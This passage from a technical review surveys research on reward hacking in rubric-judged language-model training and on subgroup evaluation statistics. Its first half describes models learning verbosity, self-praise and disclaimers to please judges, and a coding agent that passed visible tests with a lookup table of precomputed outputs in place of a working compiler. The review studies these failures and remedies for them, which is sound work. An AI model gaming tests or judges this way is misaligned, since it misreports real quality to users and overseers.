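Mahmoud and colleagues checked the judges against medical and science experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each field as passed or failed. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which gives passes and failures equal weight and is 100 when agreement is perfect. The panel members scored between 79 and 81, the strong training judge about 80, and the weak one 76 in medicine and 75 in science.

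The panel was therefore only a few points closer to the experts than the weak judge, and no closer than the strong one. When the panel rejects a criterion that the strong judge has credited, it isn't clear which is right, so some of the "exploitation" in those runs may be the panel's error. The experts had also graded answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which had not trained against these judges. The panel may be less reliable on answers from a model that has.

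The same researchers propose a cheaper warning signal that needs no reference judge. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, let the model write answers, and calculate

gap = log-probability of an answer without the rubric − log-probability of the same answer with it

averaged over the words (strictly, tokens) of the answers. The gap is normally negative. It approaches zero as the model learns to write, unprompted, the answers it would write if it could see the rubric. Within each run, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. Two curves that mostly rise together will correlate strongly anyway, so the timing of the peaks is more convincing evidence. In every run the gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, whereas the weak judge's score peaked only at or near the end of training and so gave no reason to stop.

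### Judging with and without the rubric

A panel that uses the training judge's rubric can find mistakes in applying it, but all the judges will miss anything the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore also asked the three panel models, without showing them the rubric, to compare answers from the trained model and the base model (the model before this training). The judges rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall.

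The two methods gave nearly opposite results for the medical model trained with the strong judge. Rubric-based judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while rubric-free judges preferred the base model on 78.4%. The average rubric-free ratings show where the trained model had gained and lost:

| Quality | Medical test prompts: base → trained | HealthBench prompts: base → trained |
|---|---|---|
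| Completeness | 4.56 → 5.63 | 4.60 → 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 → 4.00 | 4.78 → 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 → 2.80 | 5.42 → 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 → 4.82 | 5.82 → 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 → 5.61 | 5.11 → 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 → 3.89 | 4.64 → 4.41 |

On the medical test prompts, completeness rose by 1.07 points and factual correctness fell by 0.85. The overall rating fell more with the weak training judge than with the strong one, by about 2.3 points compared with 1 in medicine and about 1.7 compared with 0.3 in science. The panel's rubric score rose even in the runs with the weak judge. The panel consisted of three of the best models then available, but anyone relying on its rubric score would have concluded that the training had worked.

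The rubric-free comparison was not neutral, though, because the judges had instructions to count false claims and to score an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, accurate one. The scale for factual correctness also depends on the number of errors, from none (7) to five or more (1), so a longer answer can lose points even if the same share of its claims is true. Counting errors is defensible in medicine, since a patient who reads five false claims is probably worse off than one who reads two, but judges with different instructions might have preferred the longer answers. The result was also weaker on HealthBench, where the rubric-free majority preferred the base model on 57% of the prompts that produced a clear winner under both methods.

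### What the rubrics reward

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what rubrics contain. It's much easier to list facts that a good answer should include than to list every way an answer could be wrong, bloated or beside the point. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X", carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that require the absence of something, such as false statements, carried 8.6%.

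During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on safety disclaimers such as advice to see a doctor. The average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. When the researchers compared answers to the same prompt at different checkpoints, those that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). Meeting more absence criteria was not linked to length in this way.

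These results fit the idea that the model learnt to add material because almost all of the reward was for doing so, but they do not prove it, since nobody trained the same model on a more balanced rubric. Two results also complicate the explanation. Scores on criteria that require correct statements rose slightly, from 36.2% to 39.1%, and meeting more presence criteria had almost no correlation with the proportion of claims that were wrong. The longer answers seem to have contained more errors mainly because they contained more claims. Training with different weights, or with added criteria for common faults, would test the explanation directly.

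*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a sharper conflict in clinical consultations, again with a reward that adds up separate criteria. On criteria held out from training, coverage rose by five points while appropriateness fell by 28, to less than half its level before training. This happened in every training run and with both sizes of model, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Two judges from different model families, neither of which saw a rubric, also preferred the untrained model, one in about two-thirds of comparisons and the other in nearly all. Because appropriateness ended far below its starting level, this is specification overfitting under any reading of the definition.

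### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, followed the scores more closely and tried to slow the decline. They trained Qwen3 models with up to eight billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, they had both GPT-4o-mini and a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the model's answers on prompts and rubrics from outside the training data. The reference judge cost about 20 times as much, which made it impractical to use for the reward at every step.

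On the hard part of HealthBench, the largest model's two scores first rose together. The reference score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, averaging 28.2% between steps 400 and 600, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the reference score fell much further, from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% at step 600. At step 600, the two judges disagreed on many of the medical criteria. The training judge alone gave credit on about 42% of all the criteria, and the reference judge alone gave credit on only 2.5%.

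As a remedy, Yang and colleagues apply dropout to the rubric instead of the network. At each step they ignore a random share of the criteria, keep at least three, and calculate the reward from the rest. They use the same reduced rubric for all answers to a prompt in that step, so the comparison stays fair. A model that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted list may satisfy a criterion like "well-organized" each time, but under dropout it only sometimes gets credit for it.

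A little algebra shows what the random removal changes. Suppose training drops each criterion independently with probability f, and let aₖ be the amount by which criterion k puts an answer ahead of or behind the average answer to the same prompt. The answer's total lead then has

mean = (1 − f) × sum of aₖ

variance = f(1 − f) × sum of aₖ²

When f = 0.5, an answer that leads by 4 because of one criterion has an average lead of 2 under dropout, with a standard deviation of 2. An answer that leads by 1 on each of four criteria has the same average lead but a standard deviation of 1. Dropout therefore makes the reward noisier for answers that depend on a single criterion, which may slow the learning of such shortcuts. Yang and colleagues treat this as the intuition behind the method, not as an established mechanism.

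With about half the criteria dropped, the largest model's average reference score between steps 400 and 600 rose from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. A breakdown by type of criterion at step 600 shows which ones the reference judge accepted more often:

| Criteria about | Accepted, full rubric in training | Accepted, half the rubric dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine: clinical content | 50.2% | 54.1% |
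| Medicine: the patient's context (part of clinical content) | 31.3% | 44.0% |
| Medicine: communication | 35.4% | 35.9% |
| Science: comparisons | 41.9% | 55.9% |
| Science: limitations | 52.4% | 64.8% |
| Science: impact | 48.9% | 58.0% |
| Science: examples | 59.5% | 63.4% |
| Science: citations | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The gains are largest for criteria that require analysis or attention to the individual patient, and small for communication and examples. The table compares the two models at only one point in time, so it doesn't show which abilities declined first in the model trained on the full rubric.

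The medical gains may also be due to chance, because Yang and colleagues ran nearly every setting only once. They did repeat one dropout setting with the four-billion-parameter medical model, and its average reference scores were 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% for training on the full rubric. Their main results use the better run and so show a gain of three points, the largest in medicine, but the other run shows no gain. The science results are more convincing, because dropout helped at all three model sizes and the largest gain was seven points.

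Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. In science, the reference score still fell by 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. The peaks were similar with and without dropout, so developers could do about as well by stopping near the peak. They would need a reference judge to find it, and that judge's score would no longer be held-out once they used it to choose the stopping point.

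Rubrics also often contain near-duplicate criteria. If three criteria cover the same thing and training drops each with probability 0.5, it drops all three together only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore tried grouping criteria with similar wording and dropping whole groups. They report better scores than with ordinary dropout in both subjects and at all three sizes. In the repeated medical setting, however, grouping scored 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the later pair of runs but 1.1 points lower in the earlier pair.

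### Can a biased judge bend the curve?

Perhaps the answers did not get worse and the reference judge is simply harsh. Yang and colleagues reply that a fixed bias would move a judge's whole curve up or down without changing its shape. If Q is true quality, and the two judges have fixed errors b and c, then

training score = Q + b

reference score = Q + c

If each judge's error stayed constant, both scores would rise and fall by the same amount as Q. So if one score rises while the other falls, at least one judge's error must have changed during training.

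The argument is correct, but it excludes only errors that stay constant. A judge that always takes off a little for length follows a fixed rule, yet its error grows as the answers get longer. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot rule out a reference judge whose errors change with the model. In medicine, the reference score fell by about three points, so a judge that became three points harsher on the new style of answer would explain the whole fall. This kind of explanation is much less plausible for the 21.5-point fall in science.

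There is good evidence that judges' errors change during training. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria, a judge from the same family as the training judge passed answers that a judge from another family failed. After training, this happened on nearly half of the criteria. A training judge that had become too generous would explain the increase, and the rubric-free judges agreed with the judge from the other family, but the increase alone does not show which judge changed.

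Yang and colleagues read the answers to check whether they had really changed. Late in training on the full rubric, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, which supports the idea that quality fell. In science, every late answer also reached the length limit, so some may have lost points because they were cut off. That would be a real loss, but a different limit might reduce it.

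### Judges with a known bias

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by creating the bias themselves. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B with the reward

reward = clean score + 0.5 × b

where the clean score comes from an ordinary rubric judge, and b is 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and 0 if not. The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself and a particular format. The researchers tried each on instruction-following and on medical prompts. In six of the eight combinations, the reward kept climbing while the clean score fell or stopped improving. They think the model had too few chances to discover the bonus in the other two.

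They also trained a model on the clean score alone, a control that most of the other experiments lack:

| Training | IFBench, after instruction training | HealthBench, after medical training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Clean score | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Bonus for a format | 27.3 | No divergence |
| Bonus for blessings | No divergence | 43.2 |

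On IFBench, the test of unfamiliar instructions from Pyatkin and colleagues, every model that had learnt to collect a bonus did worse than the untrained one. On HealthBench, only the self-praising model did worse than the untrained one, while the other two improved, but by less than when trained with the clean score. The problem could have gone unnoticed on another metric, Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that uses a model judge. There, the self-praising model from the instruction training scored 10.5, slightly above the untrained model's 10.3. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge favours the same style.

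Exploitation began around step 68 for the bias toward blessings in medical answers but only around step 460 for the bias toward self-praise. A test that stops at step 200 could therefore reach the opposite conclusion about the same reward from one that stops at step 500. The bonus tended to affect training sooner if the feature already appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones, because training on quality then made the feature more common too. Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that looks for the start of exploitation in training logs without access to the clean score. Over six runs, its best version was off by 20 steps on average.

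### Using a second judge in the training

A second judge can also guide training if a third is kept for evaluation. In *STAR-GRPO*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite grade the same answers without the rubric and gave less weight to answers that GPT-4o-mini scored much higher than Gemini did. A difference of up to about 0.16 had no effect, while a difference of 0.3 cut an answer's weight to about 7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not used in training, graded the results.

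The independent score was higher than with ordinary training (0.317 against 0.271), and the share of criteria that only the training judge credited was lower (22.0% against 24.6%). The training judge's score was slightly lower (0.549 against 0.564), so developers who looked only at that score would have chosen the worse model. The 4.7-point gain in the independent score is larger than the three-point difference between Yang and colleagues' two runs with the same model, training rubrics and judges, but two runs are too few to show how large such differences can get.

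### Splitting accuracy in legal questions

Where questions have known answers, researchers can track accuracy instead of a reference judge's opinion. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, deliberately used a crude reward that counted citations, legal terms and words. They trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions and tested it on 320 others. Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, far below the 50% that guessing would give. Splitting the figure explains how that was possible:

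accuracy = share of questions answered × accuracy on those answered

before: 0.900 × 0.556 = 0.500

after: 0.109 × 0.657 = 0.072

The trained model had mostly stopped giving an answer. When it did answer, it was right slightly more often than before, but this is based on only about 35 answers. On a smaller test set, the answers it gave were right less often than before. Accuracy declined in all 16 types of legal task and reached zero in nine.

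Sahoo and Shenk say this shows a model that has learnt not to commit itself, but the limit on response length may be a simpler explanation. The instructions asked for the answer at the end, and the software cut off every response after 256 tokens, roughly 190 words. Because the reward favoured length, responses grew until they reached the limit, and many may have been cut off just before the answer. Testing the same model with a higher limit would show which explanation is right. Either way, the reward caused the failure, though Sahoo and Shenk trained only one model, with a reward that few developers would choose.

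They had also designed a score to warn of such problems. It used the same three features as the reward and depended mostly on length. After training, the score was close to its maximum for nearly every response, right or wrong, so they could not use it to tell which answers to trust.

### Public and hidden tests for coding agents

Coding agents, which write and revise programs with little supervision, usually work towards passing a set of tests. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. Search programs had the agents revise their code repeatedly, and some of these programs optimised by selection, keeping the version that scored best on the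 visible tests. The experiment involved no reinforcement learning.

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests whichever model they used, but their results on the hidden ones varied widely. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between visible and hidden results the reward hacking gap. They estimate that its 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grows by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program length. In their abstract, they give the figure as 28 points and do not mention that it describes the worst runs. Length is a weak predictor, with an R² of 0.21, so other differences between runs and tasks matter more.

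The most striking case was a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. One agent, Codex, ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table for its own "compiler" to look up. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program chose the table because its visible score was higher, so actual performance fell while the visible score rose.

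Such deliberate tricks were rare. More often, the agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, partly because its grouping function could not use columns from joined tables. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking, but the hidden tests are also harder, so a program with ordinary bugs would fail more of them than of the visible tests even if the agent had not tried to game the tests. Such a gap is evidence of harm only if the hidden score fell during the search.

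Adding tests of combined features to the visible set had mixed results. The gap shrank from 35 to 9 points on the database task, grew by 25 points on the compiler task, and hardly changed on several others. Zhao and colleagues think the extra tests help when an agent can combine the features but had no reason to, and can backfire when the combinations are too difficult for it.

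## Statistical studies of subgroup results

Most of the judge and hidden-test scores in those experiments are averages over all prompts or tasks. Breaking them down by subgroup could reveal losses that the averages hide, but it would also produce apparent losses that are due to chance, because each subgroup has fewer cases than the whole test set. To tell the two apart, evaluators need to know how the subgroups were chosen, how many cases each one contains and how much its score could have changed by chance.

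### How evaluators choose subgroups

The simplest approach is to fix the groups in advance, using recorded attributes such as sex, age or hospital. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Krones and colleagues, 2021) points out that even this involves many choices, some of which affect the results. For example, an evaluator who splits patients at age 65 may miss a gap that ten-year age bands would show. The paper recommends documenting these choices so that readers can interpret the results.

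Evaluators can also combine attributes to guard against fairness gerrymandering, but the groups shrink quickly. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) used hospital records of people with diabetes. A test set of 5,000 patients included 2,689 women, 620 women over 80, and only six Hispanic women over 80. Combining race, age and sex gave 32 groups, and nearly half of them had fewer than 25 patients. Evaluators often leave out such groups or merge them into "other", which can hide harm to the people in them.

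Sometimes nobody has recorded the attribute that defines an important subgroup. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) describes how one diagnostic label can cover several kinds of case that look different, so a model may do well on the label as a whole but badly on one kind. It reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. To find such subsets, researchers can label the cases in more detail, look for patterns in the model's errors or use an algorithm to group similar images.

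D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. Comparing its results on marked and unmarked lesions would expose the problem, but only if the marks had been recorded. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), which deals with medical images that lack such records, warns that the information developers have doesn't always reveal important failures.

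### Groups found by an algorithm

Slice discovery algorithms look for subgroups ("slices") on which a classifier performs poorly, without using group labels. *Domino* (2022) represents each input as a vector, using a model that places images close to text with a similar meaning. It then clusters the vectors, taking the classifier's errors into account, so that each cluster should contain similar inputs with a similar rate of error. Because images and text share the same vector space, the method can also suggest a text description of each cluster.

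In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether such tools lead people to correct conclusions. They applied Domino and a similar algorithm, PlaneSpot, to a model that detects objects in everyday photographs, and used random samples of the model's errors for comparison. Fifteen participants looked at the resulting slices and wrote 180 hypotheses about where the model did badly, for example that it missed a certain object in a certain setting.

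To check each hypothesis, the researchers collected up to 40 images that matched it and compared the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on 100 typical images of the same object. Participants were right more often with the two algorithms than with the random errors. However, how coherent a slice looked, measured by how many of the 20 images shown fitted the participant's description, had no significant association with whether the hypothesis was correct. Participants also often drew different conclusions from the same slice.

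One reason is that these slices have a high proportion of errors and so leave out many of the model's successes. If most of the stop signs that a model missed were in snow, snow might be the cause, or most of the stop signs in the dataset might be snowy. Telling these explanations apart requires the model's accuracy on all snowy stop signs.

Newer methods make more use of language models. *GH-ESD* (2025) uses a language model to form hypotheses about where an image model fails, then ranks images by how well they match each hypothesis. *CASPER* (2026) is more practical and uses slices to decide which tests to run first after someone changes a system built on a language model.

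Researchers usually evaluate slice discovery on data where they already know some of the groups with high error. *CB-SLICE* (2026) uses a common measure, Precision@10. For each known group, it takes the ten most typical members of every discovered slice and records the highest share that belongs to the group. It then averages these shares over the known groups. Because only the best match counts, a method that returns more slices has more chances to score well by luck. If a known group makes up 10% of the data, one random set of ten images will score 0.1 on average, but the best of twenty random sets will score about 0.3. The measure also doesn't penalise a method for returning spurious slices alongside the best match.

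### How chance affects a group's score

If a model has a true accuracy of p on a group, and the test set contains n independent cases from it, the standard error of the group's score is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For an accuracy of 90% and 100 cases, the standard error is 3 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 6 points. Halving its width would take four times as many cases.

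A comparison between two groups is less certain still, because both scores vary. If each group has 100 cases and the model is 90% accurate on one, its accuracy on the other has to be about 15 points lower for a standard test at the 5% level to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In a group of six, a model that is right 90% of the time is more likely than not to get a perfect score. *KAISEN* (2026), a protocol for auditing models that predict medical risks, therefore sets a minimum group size and reports how large a difference the audit could have detected. It also warns that a test with too few cases is not evidence that the groups fare equally.

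Testing many groups creates the opposite problem. A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing is wrong, so the chance of at least one false alarm in twenty independent tests is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

The worst-group score has a related bias. Suppose that a model is exactly 90% accurate on each of twenty groups of equal size. Some groups will score above 90% by luck and others below, and the worst-group score picks out the unluckiest:

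| Cases per group | 95% interval for one group | Expected score of the worst of twenty groups |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±12 points | 78% |
| 100 | ±6 points | 84% |
| 1,000 | ±2 points | 88% |

The expected worst score also depends on the number of groups. With five groups of 100 instead of twenty groups of 100, it would be between 86% and 87%. Evaluators should therefore compare worst-group scores only when the groups and their sizes are the same.

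The bias can also make a useless remedy look effective. Developers might pick the group that scored 84%, retrain the model to help it, and test the new model on 100 fresh cases from that group. Even if the retraining does nothing, they should expect a score of 90%, because the group's first score was low only by chance. The old model, tested on the same fresh cases, would show the same six-point gain.

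### Paired comparisons and corrections

A comparison of models before and after optimisation is much more precise if both are tested on the same cases. In the invented example of the housing association, accuracy on the 100 rare messages fell from 80% to 62%. If the developers had used a different 100 messages each time, the 95% interval for the change would run from about −30 to −6 percentage points.

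They used the same messages, so they can ignore those that both models got right or both got wrong. Suppose that b = 22 messages went from right to wrong and c = 4 went from wrong to right. The standard error of the change is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n = √(26 − 3.24)/100

or 4.8 points, which gives a narrower interval of about −27 to −9. There is also a simple test. If neither direction were more likely, the 26 changes should split roughly evenly, and a split as lopsided as 22 to 4 would occur only about once in 2,000 times.

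To limit false alarms across twenty groups, developers can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by twenty and flags only groups with a p-value below 0.0025. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if nothing is wrong. The correction keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, but it misses many real losses.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than the Bonferroni correction. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the k-th one with a threshold of k × 0.05/20, and flags every group up to the last one at or below its threshold. If the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.007 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05, Bonferroni flags one group, and Benjamini–Hochberg flags three because its first four thresholds are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.01.

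*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses this procedure to limit what it calls the false flagging rate, the expected share of flagged groups that are not disadvantaged. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) explains that if no group is disadvantaged, this rate equals the chance of flagging at least one group. The procedure's standard guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or related in certain ways. Groups like "women" and "women over 80" overlap, so evaluators need to check whether the guarantee still applies.

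Running fewer tests also reduces false alarms. *KAISEN* names one measure in advance, the largest difference in error rates between any two groups, and formally tests only that. It compares the observed difference with those from 5,000 random reshufflings of the group labels. It reports other measures, such as calibration, only as description.

Which error matters more depends on the use. In a medical system, missing a real loss could be worse than investigating a false alarm. Evaluators could then flag groups on weak evidence at first, as long as they collect new cases from each flagged group before concluding that the model has harmed that group.

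### Pooling estimates across groups

For very small groups, evaluators can borrow information from the rest of the data. A simple version, known as empirical Bayes, moves each group's score towards the average:

estimate = average + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (group's score − average)

where τ is the standard deviation of the true differences between groups and σ is the standard error of this group's score. It follows the same logic as the earlier M = V + E model, in which only part of a high score reflected true value. If the average is 90%, τ is 3 points and a group of 25 scores 78%, then σ is about 6 points and the estimate is 87.6%. A group of 900 with the same score would have a σ of about 1 point and an estimate of 79.2%.

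Herlihy and colleagues use a more flexible method based on regression. It predicts a group's score from its members' race, age and sex, the exact combination of the three, and facts such as how often they had been in hospital. A penalty keeps the weight small on any feature that the data doesn't clearly support. With no penalty, the method returns each group's ordinary score, and with a very large one, it gives every group the same score.

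To test the method, they trained a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They treated its results on 73,988 admissions as the truth and repeatedly drew test sets of 5,000. The pooled estimates were much closer to the truth than the ordinary group scores, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Simpler methods such as empirical Bayes did about as well overall. The method's 95% intervals remained reliable and were up to 20% narrower than the ordinary ones.

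They also tested which features helped explain the differences between groups. For accuracy and the false positive rate, race, age and sex still mattered after they accounted for the patients' medical history. For the false negative rate, they found no differences, but the intervals were so wide that they considered the data inconclusive.

Pooling misrepresents groups that really are unusual. If the model's true accuracy on the group of 25 were 78%, the pooled estimate of 87.6% would hide most of the harm. It therefore seems sensible to report the group's own score and interval next to the pooled estimate.

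### Confirming a discovered group

If somebody finds a group by searching through the results, it's hard to say how many other groups the search effectively tested, so the usual corrections for multiple testing don't apply directly. It's better to write down a rule for which cases belong to the group, apply it to cases that weren't used in the search, and test the group once. If the evaluators have no fresh cases, they can split the data in half before searching, search one half, and test the group on the other.

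A poor rule for defining a group can make matters worse if developers use that group to choose a model. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) examined this on the Follicles dataset. When researchers ranked models using accurate group labels, the relationship between validation and test scores was fragile, but the top-ranked model was still the best on the test. When they used labels from an automatic method, the relationship disappeared and the ranking was little better than a random choice. The automatic method may have found a different pattern from the one that mattered.

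### Why a gap need not be the model's fault

A gap can be too large to be chance and still not be due to a flaw in the model. In this invented example, a model reads scans, some of which are clear and some borderline. It is right on 95% of clear scans and 70% of borderline ones, whichever group the patient belongs to:

| Group | Clear scans | Borderline scans | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
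| A | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| B | 40% | 60% | 80% |

The ten-point gap comes entirely from the case mix, since group B has more borderline scans. If 70% is the best anyone can do on those scans, no model could close the gap without doing worse on group A.

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) considers the best possible predictor, one that gives the true probability of the outcome for anyone with given characteristics. In all the situations the paper studies, even this predictor can perform differently across groups, and more data would not change that. Differing base rates have a similar effect, as in the COMPAS dispute.

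They propose comparing each group with the whole population after giving it the same mix of cases:

adjusted gap = group's score − population's score, reweighted to the group's mix

In the example, reweighting the population to 40% clear and 60% borderline scans gives an accuracy of 80%. Group B's actual accuracy is also 80%, so the adjusted gap is zero.

The right way to reweight depends on why the groups differ. If people with the same characteristics face the same risk in every group, evaluators should match the groups on those characteristics. If the groups differ only in how common the outcome is, evaluators should match them on the outcome, provided the model doesn't use group membership. If the model already makes the best possible predictions for each group, matching on predicted risk is enough.

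Pfohl and colleagues tried this on US census data. Differences in the recorded characteristics explained much of the gaps between racial and ethnic groups when a model predicted whether somebody earned more than $50,000, but less when a model predicted who had public health insurance. Adding race or ethnicity to the insurance model's inputs improved its predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that the other characteristics were related to insurance coverage differently in different groups.

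A model can perform poorly and still have an adjusted gap of zero. Suppose the training data contained few borderline scans, and the model is right on only 50% of them instead of 70%. Overall accuracy would fall to 86% in group A and 68% in group B. The adjusted gap would still be zero because the model does equally badly on borderline scans from both groups, even though better training would help group B more. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate such errors from unavoidable ones.

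A gap between subgroups still matters when its cause is known. Herlihy and colleagues discuss the possibility that speech recognition makes more mistakes for some speakers because their recordings are noisier. Those speakers would still get worse transcripts, but developers who knew the cause could work on handling noise.

The hardest case is a test set that doesn't represent the people the model will be used on. If a clinic's records include most of the healthy people in one group but few of those in another, a model that fits the records will overestimate risk in the second group. Evaluators can't detect this error by breaking down the same records unless they know or assume something about who is missing.

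### Separating an old gap from a new loss

Specification overfitting covers only the changes caused by optimisation. Before retraining, accuracy was already ten points lower on the housing association's rare messages than on its common ones, and after retraining the gap was 30 points. Differences in difficulty may explain the original gap, but they don't explain the 18-point fall in accuracy on rare messages, because both models handled the same messages with the same labels.

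Case mix can still determine which group loses more accuracy after optimisation. Suppose 20% of group A's scans and 60% of group B's are borderline. If optimisation reduced accuracy on borderline scans from 70% to 50% and left the rest unchanged, overall accuracy would fall by four points in group A and twelve in group B, even though the model treated similar scans alike in both groups. Biased labels are a greater problem for a before-and-after comparison, because a model that improves could appear to get worse if the labels for one group are often wrong.

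Even a clear change in subgroup scores on the same cases may come from the random seed rather than the optimisation. The seed determines random choices in training, such as the network's starting weights and the order of the examples. D'Amour and colleagues saw its effect in applications ranging from medical imaging to language. The models' faults differed between seeds, which suggests that the data had not forced them to rely on the wrong clues.

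This is why the housing association needs to retrain several times with and without the typo messages. Suppose that it trains five models each way and gets these accuracies on the 100 rare messages:

| Training | Five seeds | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78, 84, 80, 75, 83 | 80 |
| With typos | 62, 70, 66, 59, 68 | 65 |

Two ordinary models can differ by nine points, so a nine-point fall after a single retraining would be weak evidence that the training caused it. But the means differ by 15 points, with a 95% interval of about 9 to 21 points after allowing for variation between seeds. This interval doesn't account for the chance that these 100 messages are unrepresentative of rare messages in general. Checking that would require more messages, since more seeds would only measure the training's effect on these messages more precisely.

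Looking for the group whose accuracy fell most introduces the same bias as looking for the worst group. If exactly one of two equally good models is right on ten of every 100 cases, the largest fall in accuracy from one model to the other among twenty groups of 100 cases will average about six percentage points. A sensible control is to calculate the largest fall between pairs of ordinary models, then check whether the largest fall after optimisation is clearly bigger.

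Training a model with several seeds can also show whether its worst-group score predicts performance on other data. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) trained models with five seeds and tested them on data in which the relationship between a case's source and its label had changed. Models with better worst-group accuracy on familiar data were not reliably better on the changed data. But with only five models, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily have missed a useful relationship.

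### Subsets where better models do worse

Models that are more accurate in one setting usually also do better in another. If researchers test many chest X-ray models at a new hospital, for example, the ranking tends to be similar to that at the original hospitals. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for parts of the new data where this pattern reverses. Their method, OODSelect, works as follows:

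1. Train many varied models on data from the original setting and measure their accuracy on other cases from that setting.
2. Run the models on every case from the new setting and record which ones each model gets right.
3. Search for a subset of a chosen size S on which the models' accuracy is as negatively correlated as possible with their original accuracy.

The search minimises

correlation + λ(S − size of subset)²

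where the second term keeps the subset close to the chosen size. The researchers used up to 4,200 models per dataset. They used 60% of the models for the search, 20% to choose among its results and the remaining 20% to measure the correlations they report. These are the largest subsets they found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower:

| Dataset | Correlation on all new cases | Largest reversed subset | Correlation on that subset |
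|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 |
| Toxic comments | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 |
| Objects, photo collections | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 |
| Wild animals | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 |
| Objects, sketches | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 |

A news article by Jarvis (2026), *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes one of the researchers as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6 to 75 percent of the new data. This claim is stronger than the table supports, because a correlation of −0.3 across many models is only a weak tendency. Smaller subsets showed much stronger reversals, though, with a correlation of −0.99 on 30,000 of the X-rays (42% of the total).

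### Does the search create the subsets?

A large subset on which the ranking of two models reverses is less alarming than it looks, because somebody can produce one just by choosing which examples to leave out. Suppose model A gets 800 of 1,000 images right and model B gets 700 right. Both are right on 600 images, only A is right on 200, only B is right on 100, and both are wrong on 100. If somebody leaves out 101 of the images that only A gets right, B wins by 700 to 699 on the remaining 899 images, which are about 90% of the data.

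A reversal is much harder to produce from noise alone with thousands of models, and the results on held-out models are good evidence that the searches found more than noise. The reversal also persisted when Salaudeen and colleagues searched with some model families and tested with others, though its strength changed. Random subsets kept the usual positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong usually had a correlation near zero. So the better models tend to share certain mistakes that weaker models avoid.

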